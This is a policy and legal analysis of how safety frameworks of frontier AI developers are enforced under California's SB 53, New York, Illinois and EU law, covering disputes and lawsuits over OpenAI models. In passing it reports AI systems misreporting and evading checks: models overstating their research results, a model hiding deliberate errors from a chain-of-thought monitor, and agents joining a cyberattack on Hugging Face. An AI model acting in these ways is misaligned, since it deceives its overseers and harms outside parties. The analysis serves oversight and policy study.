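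This division of labour is sensible. Resident examiners learn where a company keeps its records and which staff disagree with its conclusions, but they may grow too friendly with people they see every day. The visiting specialists are less likely to do so and can compare companies. Residents would also cover the period before the 45 days begin. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

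### Why AI research automation is harder to test than hacking

A hacking test has an obvious end point, because the model either controls the network or it doesn't. AISI can run the test on its own computers and repeat it for a few hundred dollars. Research automation, by contrast, depends on how a company uses its models. Two developers with the same model could get very different results if one lets agents run experiments overnight and the other has a person approve each step. An evaluator who receives only the model can't see how the developer uses it.

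Growth in computing power also makes it harder to tell whether AI has sped up research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. Suppose the yearly gain rises to 81-fold. If computing power grew 27-fold and efficiency threefold, the company bought a lot of chips, but its research on algorithms went no faster than before. If both grew ninefold, that research sped up as well. An evaluator needs purchase records and training logs to tell these cases apart, and must still judge how much of the faster research was due to AI.

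Epoch AI tried to remove some of this ambiguity in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so graders of such tests must check the results themselves.

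Epoch's design gives a clear score, but it stops working once the answer gets into the training data. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so memory may explain part of their improvement. Evaluators inside a company could avoid this problem by using its unpublished discoveries as test questions. The low scores are only weak evidence against Anthropic's declaration in November, because they come from one task and older models, and the declaration was partly about future models.

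METR measured the pace of progress instead, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI had just published its record of this loss, measured on its own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard formulas relating loss to computing power and data would have suggested a slowdown.

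METR's sevenfold figure measures something different from the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold. The threshold concerns how long it takes to produce a new generation's worth of improvement, and nobody has established how far loss must fall to count as a generation. METR's calculation also doesn't separate the contribution of automated research from that of more chips or better data. The figure is still the strongest public sign that something has changed at OpenAI, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that progress is continuing at its old pace. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's decision to publish the underlying figures an excellent sign. Because METR's calculation depended on that voluntary decision, a statute should require developers to report the same figures to the agency on a schedule.

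Epoch's and METR's results are compatible. A company could speed up a great deal by automating the engineering and running more experiments, while people still supply most of the new ideas. Rung 2 evaluators therefore shouldn't rely on any single test. They should also see how much computing power goes to experiments that agents run, who or what wrote the changes to the training code, and what the company's planners expect next year. They will still have to use judgement, so an agency should ask them for a probability that the threshold has been met and their reasons. A yes or no would hide how uncertain they are.

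### What whistleblowers add

Employees can report things evaluators didn't think to ask about, such as a test that managers cancelled or a warning they overruled. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) lists whistleblower protection among SB 53's main provisions. The law bars developers from retaliating against staff who handle critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company.

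This could raise the chance of detection considerably. Suppose five employees know their company has crossed a threshold and is concealing it, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 41%. In the earlier example, a 27% chance of detection was enough for a fine of 3% of revenue to deter concealment, although the authorities would also have to act on the report. Real employees influence each other, and many own shares in the company, so the true chance of a report could be much lower.

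SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover the first person to notice that agents are doing most of the research, who could be an ordinary engineer with no responsibility for safety. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees too, but only when they report a suspected violation of the law. If a statute made late declaration illegal, the general law would protect an engineer who reported it. Embedded evaluators would need separate protection because they don't work for the developer. The version of AB 1405 that LegiList summarises would have barred auditors from silencing or punishing whistleblowers on their own staff, but it wouldn't have stopped a developer from ending an evaluator's access after an unwelcome report.

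## Requiring by statute that developers follow their own frameworks

Evaluators and employees can reveal that a company has broken its own safety framework, but the company faces no penalty for the breach itself unless a statute makes the framework binding. California's SB 53 has made frameworks binding since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union gets a similar result by different means. All of them let companies write their own commitments, so the laws' effect depends heavily on how precise those commitments are and who interprets them. Two public disputes over OpenAI's models have raised both issues.

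### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the statute in full. The statute applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that used its models to automate AI research and sold very little could therefore have an extremely capable model and no duty to write a framework.

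The central duty takes up one sentence. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten topics:

- national standards, international standards and industry best practices
- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities
- the mitigations it applies after assessing a model
- its review of those assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
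- its use of outside assessors
- updates to the framework
- security for unreleased model weights
- its response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight

When a large developer deploys a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish these summaries for a model it keeps within the company.

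For internal use, the developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This summary is the closest thing in California law to the report on rung 1 of the illustrative ladder, but it covers only catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. A developer that judged that its research agents posed no such risk would have no duty to say how much of its research they do.

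SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers only statements. If a company honestly misreads its framework, leaves out a safeguard and announces that it has complied, the announcement may be excusable, but the missing safeguard is still a violation.

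Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a civil penalty for a missing or deficient document, a prohibited statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, and its penalty section doesn't authorize anyone to halt a model or order a safeguard.

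The legislature's findings in California's AI safety law mention due care, but none of the duties that follow requires it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* therefore overstates the law when it describes the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. Its observation that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do is better supported.

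### New York, Illinois and the European Union

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models should publish and implement safety frameworks, reflected in the three state laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The agreement extends in places to identical sentences, but the details differ.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers the same ten topics as California's law but requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, where California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's attorney general could therefore argue in court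 that a framework full of "appropriate" measures isn't detailed enough to comply.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. The office could probably use that power to say how much detail is enough, and it may consider further reporting requirements. The law does not clearly let it set a capability threshold or choose a safeguard. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement consists mostly of names, addresses and owners, which makes it closer to a registration than a licence.

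Illinois added a requirement for an annual audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and its framework and audit duties begin in 2028, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

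An Illinois auditor, though, checks whether a developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. A developer with a very high threshold and weak safeguards could therefore get a clean report every year.

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a provider can follow its safety and security chapter to show that it meets the Act. Under the Code, the provider defines measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The provider must also explain how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not proceed if the risk is too high.

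OpenAI's compliance framework also serves as the public summary of its framework under the Code. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. This seems inconsistent with the Code, which expects tiers for all four risks, although the full version for regulators may contain more.

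Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can therefore challenge a safeguard as inadequate, which no American state can do under its framework law.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and Code |
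| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| What the framework must do | Describe the developer's approach to ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it handles the same topics | Describe its approach to the same topics | Define measurable tiers and justify the risk it accepts |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
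| Independent check | None | None | Annual compliance audit | AI Office can evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to restrict a model on safety grounds | None | None | None | Yes |

For three violations, a developer could owe at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York or Illinois. A company with Anthropic's revenue could owe about $2 billion in Europe. By the earlier calculation of when concealment is profitable, only the European maximum is in the right range to deter concealment.

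But the European rules are poorly suited to AI research automation. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that the law doesn't cover an automated researcher it never sells at all, whereas the American statutes at least explicitly mention internal use.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

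In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cyber capability. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which is about safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against such misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High for cyber capability. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

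OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that can hack but loses track of its task after an hour has fewer chances to do serious damage on its own. But the framework's text supports that reading less well. The safeguards come with the High rating, and if the framework had stated the autonomy condition plainly, OpenAI wouldn't have needed a separate report to explain it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

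Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, and Nolan reports that it had no definitive way to assess this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. That doesn't prove the new model had long-range autonomy, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind. But OpenAI says elsewhere that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have applied the safeguards.

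The Midas Project has the better reading of the framework, but it hasn't proved a breach. It complained about a release, while the requirement concerns large-scale internal deployment. A court would need to know how widely OpenAI's staff used the model and what protections were running at the time, and outsiders don't have that information.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear commitment in a developer's framework. It requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, but a framework isn't part of the act. A statute could settle this by applying the stricter reading unless the developer published a narrower one before relying on it. Under that rule, a clarification published with the model would have been too late to cover any earlier internal use.

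The same complaint might fail today for a different reason. In February, OpenAI hadn't yet published its separate compliance framework, so the Preparedness Framework seems to have been the document SB 53 required it to follow. Since May, OpenAI has named the compliance framework as its framework under SB 53. In that document, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" but doesn't list safeguards for a given level of cyber capability. If OpenAI now skipped a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general might have to show that it had made a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk, which is harder than showing that it didn't do what it had promised.

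### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September complaint concerned the new document. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, a preview of it, and GPT-6 Astra, and Forlini found no risk tier for any of the three in the system cards. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the compliance framework explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

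OpenAI's best defence is that the compliance framework says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI also never explicitly promises to publish a tier for each model.

Other sentences in the document have no such qualification. OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers for each risk category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also says that models go through tests before deployment that indicate whether they have reached a new tier, and that it documents the results in the report that SB 53 requires. The statute requires a public summary of those results. OpenAI should therefore either have given the public a summary of what it found when it assessed the tiers or be able to explain why assessing them was inappropriate or impracticable.

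How much the omission matters depends on the category:

- **Cyber offence.** Tier 3 repeats much of the wording of the Critical threshold, which OpenAI said Astra had met. Any reader can work out the tier, so a missing label withholds very little. It would also be odd to argue that assigning one was impracticable.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The tiers and the Preparedness Framework both look at how much a model helps a novice, so OpenAI's published assessments again contain most of the answer.
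- **Harmful manipulation.** The framework lists no tiers, so OpenAI had none to assign. Any breach here would be of the European Code.
- **Loss of control.** The Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this category, according to the Midas Project, so readers can't infer the tier from anything else.

The complaint is strongest on loss of control. In the underperformance test described earlier, Astra hid most of its deliberate errors from a chain-of-thought monitor. That result raises the question of whether Astra belongs in Tier 2, and OpenAI should have published an answer. The result alone doesn't put Astra in that tier, because following an instruction to cheat on one test falls far short of the reliable evasion that Tier 2 describes.

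OpenAI's framework calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for risks related to AI self-improvement, which matter most for research automation. OpenAI could therefore cite that label in reply only for the other loss-of-control risks.

The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. In California, it is $1 million if the missing tiers are one continuing failure, $3 million if each release is a violation, and $9 million if each release is a separate violation for each of the three categories that have tiers. On New York's scale, nine violations could bring penalties of up to $25 million. A legislature could avoid a dispute over counting by defining a violation as one missing assessment for one model.

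Even with a complete set of tiers, a regulator would not know what OpenAI has to do. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the framework contains no such list, and OpenAI promises in it only measures suited to the model's capability and deployment. This is a serious problem for rung 3 of the illustrative ladder, because a government using OpenAI's compliance framework would have almost nothing specific to make compulsory. A statute could require the written finding proposed earlier for each new frontier model to also include the model's level in each category, or the reason for not assessing it, and the safeguards now due.

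### Whether California has enforced the law

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known in either dispute. In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The California Attorney General's Office has since pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

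The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, but not SB 53. The opening allegations are about Hugging Face, not safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex or missing tiers. SB 53 could still play a part in the case because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes.

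SB 53 may be poorly suited to that incident. According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a cyberattack on another company that lasted about two and a half days, yet OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it. Loss of control and theft of model weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI originally opposed the law.

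The attorney general's silence on the two disputes doesn't show that OpenAI complied, since investigations are often confidential and the law is less than a year old. But the first complaint is almost ten months old, and the state hasn't told any developer whether OpenAI's reading was acceptable. An agency that could issue a short public interpretation would have helped both OpenAI and its critics.

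### No minimum for the threshold or the safeguard

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework that sets its research automation threshold at a tenfold increase in the pace of progress and promises that "senior managers will consider appropriate measures" once a model reaches it. If the framework also covers the other topics SB 53 requires, it probably satisfies the law. The developer then complies as long as its senior managers consider measures, even if they adopt none. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor because developers need only adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it, and not violate it.

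The law also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If a company makes 20 promises that outsiders can check and fails to keep 5% of them, it can expect one violation. With only two such promises, a company with the same failure rate can expect 0.1 violations. The first company's legal risk is ten times as high, even if its models are much safer. The $1 million cap keeps the financial effect small, but a company's lawyers will probably also care about lawsuits and news coverage.

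xAI broke its own numerical limit on dishonesty before SB 53 was in force. If that happened now, California would have an easy case, and xAI could avoid the next one by leaving the number out of its framework.

SB 53's annual update process won't fix this. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine which developers have to write a framework, but they don't affect how good it has to be.

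Framework-compliance laws are still a useful base for an escalation ladder. They require every large developer to put its promises in writing, and they gave the Midas Project something to check.

### Federal preemption

SB 53 explicitly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Drafters elsewhere should think hard before copying the second exception, because an agency that wanted a model without a certain safeguard might be able to set aside the duty by contract, without a vote in Congress.

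The Trump administration has wanted broader preemption for at least a year. An executive order in December 2025 called for a single federal standard, and a White House policy framework followed in March. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, notes that two earlier attempts to preempt state AI policy through legislation had failed. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or a court to do it.

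The June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would very likely cover all three state framework laws. In their place, large developers would have federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three years is also a long time in this field, since no company had published a safety framework three years before the draft came out.

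Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but would create a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models. That could be a good trade, because no state's framework law includes a power to block unsafe models. Replacing the state laws with just another duty to publish and disclose would gain little beyond uniformity, and could end the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

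To avoid a gap in which neither state nor federal law binds developers, a bill could keep state framework duties in force until the federal regulator has accepted a developer's framework and can penalise breaches of it. Illinois already has a version of this, which lets developers follow a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent, including on independent audits, and treats failure to meet that standard as a violation of Illinois law.

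### Constitutional challenges

As of July 2026 there had been no federal challenge to the California or New York law, according to WSGR Data Advisor, which considers the Illinois law more exposed because of its audit requirement. A company could also sue, probably starting with a First Amendment claim. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions on a disputed subject, the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe.

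California has a stronger defense here than it had in that case, because a safety framework mostly describes how a company runs its own operations and SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets and security. The duty to follow the framework is even easier to defend, because it regulates the company's conduct rather than its speech.

Opponents could also argue that one state shouldn't regulate a national industry. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

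A successful speech challenge could do damage even if it removed only the duty to publish. Companies would have to follow frameworks that outsiders couldn't read, and without published frameworks nobody could have brought either complaint against OpenAI. A drafter can limit the damage by also requiring developers to file the complete framework confidentially with the regulator. The regulator could then compare a company's conduct with its promises even if a court struck down the duty to publish.

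## Enforcing safety promises through general law

A framework-compliance law binds a developer only to the document the developer names as its framework, which may not contain its strongest promises. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework with risk tiers but no binding mitigations, and kept its detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. Older laws on deception, securities, government purchasing and negligence can still apply to voluntary policies, blog posts and system cards. None of these laws mentions AI thresholds, so they apply to safety promises only indirectly.

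### Deception under federal consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, must prove that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was important to their choices. It doesn't have to prove intent or injury. Only the FTC can sue under Section 5.

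The best precedents concern privacy policies, which companies also wrote themselves. In 2002, the FTC accused Microsoft of overstating the security of its Passport login service, although the agency knew of no break-in. Microsoft settled and accepted a 20-year order to run a security programme and submit to regular outside assessments. A case against an AI developer that overstated its monitoring of internal research agents could look much the same.

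The usual remedy is an order to stop the practice and fix its causes. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC can't recover consumers' losses through the court injunctions it used to rely on, and it generally can't fine a first offender for deception. But it can seek fines from a company that violates an existing order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order.

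The main obstacle is showing that a safety framework matters to consumers, since hardly anyone reads one before choosing a chatbot. The FTC would have a better case if a developer had used the same promise to sell coding agents to small businesses. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that on 14 October the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

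### State consumer and unfair-competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue, as can private parties who have lost money or property. Courts can issue injunctions and order restitution, but only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties.

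The state's November suit against OpenAI tests how far this law applies to a developer's research. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court accepts this theory, a company's public statements could make it answerable for models it never sells, including those it uses to automate AI research.

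Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This gap proves deception only if OpenAI led people to believe that the 27 were all or most of the incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

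California is seeking a court order, restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting violations by the number of people misled could produce a far larger sum. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. One defendant would need 220,000 violations, at $2,500 each, to owe the $550 million that declaring a crossing cost a developer in the earlier example.

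The obstacle for a state is getting the facts. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A lawsuit lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to disclose more, but that takes time.

In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive practices law, alleging that Altman personally directed safety policies for ChatGPT. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* puts the penalty at up to $10,000 per wilful violation. Florida followed this in September with a motion to stop OpenAI's work on new models unless someone outside the company supervised it. According to Bot Mutiny, which relays Reuters, the motion was still pending in mid-November, and OpenAI said it had paused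 training of its most capable models after the filing. The timing doesn't establish that the motion caused the pause. If the judge granted the motion, the result would resemble rung 2 of the illustrative ladder, a halt until the evaluators arrive.

### The nonprofits' suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same California law. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they also want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. A court that granted this second request would impose a rung 4 restriction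 on AI research automation without any threshold.

According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- putting powerful models into use despite a risk of catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that could slip out of their developers' control

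They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

The suit relies more on warnings than on broken promises. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These quotations help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't establish that building the systems is illegal.

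The nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), which lets an organisation count staff time it diverted to fighting the practice it is suing over. Winning on the merits looks harder. Hacking is already illegal, although prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended it. No statute bans automated research, so the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that it is unfair or a nuisance, and then help the judge define "more capable". The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone can easily sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. A narrower order about agents that attack outside systems seems more likely than a freeze.

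### Statements to investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, which makes securities law much more relevant to its safety claims. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy the registered shares can sue if the registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Rule 10b-5 also covers statements made elsewhere, potentially including those in a system card, but it requires intent or recklessness, and private investors must show that they relied on the statement and lost money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue without proving reliance or loss. Investors can win damages, and the SEC can seek fines and injunctions.

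The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to a "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, which is probably too vague to sue over. The risk factors are more specific. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. Such a warning usually protects a company, but not if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on that basis over a data exposure the company had discovered and kept quiet. A developer could face the same claim if it warned that safeguards "may" fall behind when its own staff had concluded that they already had.

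Federal law shields many forward-looking statements by public companies, but not those made in an initial public offering. That exclusion matters for a threshold like Anthropic's, which depends partly on what the company expects from future models.

The potential losses are large enough to affect a decision about concealment. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion hides that it has crossed a safety threshold, and its shares fall by 2% when the news comes out. If investors bought a tenth of the shares at the inflated price, they lost about $2 billion, roughly the size of the 3% fine in the earlier calculation. These figures are invented, and lawsuits usually recover much less, but a company counting only safety fines would miss this potential loss.

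A serious limit of securities law is that a company can comply by being frank about a bad plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not unilaterally slow frontier AI development and that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement. Investors who know this can't complain that Anthropic deceived them when it goes ahead with the plan. Securities law may therefore force a company to reveal that it has crossed a threshold without making it implement the safeguard it promised.

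### Government contracts and false claims

Under the False Claims Act, the government must prove that a contractor knowingly or recklessly made a false claim for payment, and that the falsehood was important to the decision to pay. The Justice Department can sue, and so can a whistleblower, who normally keeps 15–30% of the money recovered. A contractor found liable owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim.

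The gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented the systems' cybersecurity. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had breached the systems. An agency could treat a missing AI safeguard the same way if the contract had required that safeguard.

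In July 2025, the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers. If a court treated the full $200 million as the government's loss, triple damages would be $600 million, slightly more than the $550 million cost of declaring a crossing in the earlier example.

The main obstacle is that an agency that badly wants the newest model might keep paying for it despite knowing of a breach. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such continued payment is strong evidence that the breach wasn't important.

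Officials can also stop buying from a developer, but the law limits their reasons for doing so. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports a ruling that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract negotiations. A contract clause agreed at the start gives officials a firmer basis for cutting off a contractor than a security label applied during a dispute.

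### Negligence and a company's own rules

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, acted unreasonably, and thereby caused them harm. Only people who were harmed can normally sue, and the remedy is compensation. Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, who filed the nonprofits' suit, also represents a woman who alleges psychiatric injury from ChatGPT. Redmond (2026), in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, reports her claim that OpenAI and Microsoft rushed the product out without adequate safeguards.

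A safety framework can help such a plaintiff, because American courts often let a jury treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though usually not as the legal standard itself. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a slip-and-fall case, Indiana's Supreme Court explained that a company may ask more of its staff than the law does. If a company's rules set the legal standard, a cautious company would increase its liability by writing a strict manual. The same concern applies to an AI developer that sets a strict safety threshold.

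In a negligence case, a developer can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors are no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them. OpenAI's point that every major lab faces misaligned agents would therefore be only a partial defense.

The greatest obstacle to enforcing safety promises about AI research automation is proving causation. If an automated research programme produced a dangerous model two generations later, a victim would have to trace the harm back to a safeguard the developer had skipped. Hugging Face would have a far easier case over July's break-in, since it knows who attacked it and what they accessed.

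### Contracts, reliance and OpenAI's agreements with attorneys general

A customer who sues for breach of contract must show that the safety promise was part of the contract. Someone without a contract can sometimes sue if the company made a clear promise and they were harmed by reasonably relying on it. Courts usually award money to plaintiffs who win. Litigation over privacy policies is a discouraging precedent for such claims. In 2004, a federal court in Minnesota rejected Northwest Airlines passengers' contract claim over the airline's online privacy policy, partly because the policy was a general statement and the passengers didn't claim to have read it. Most members of the public would have the same difficulty suing over a safety framework.

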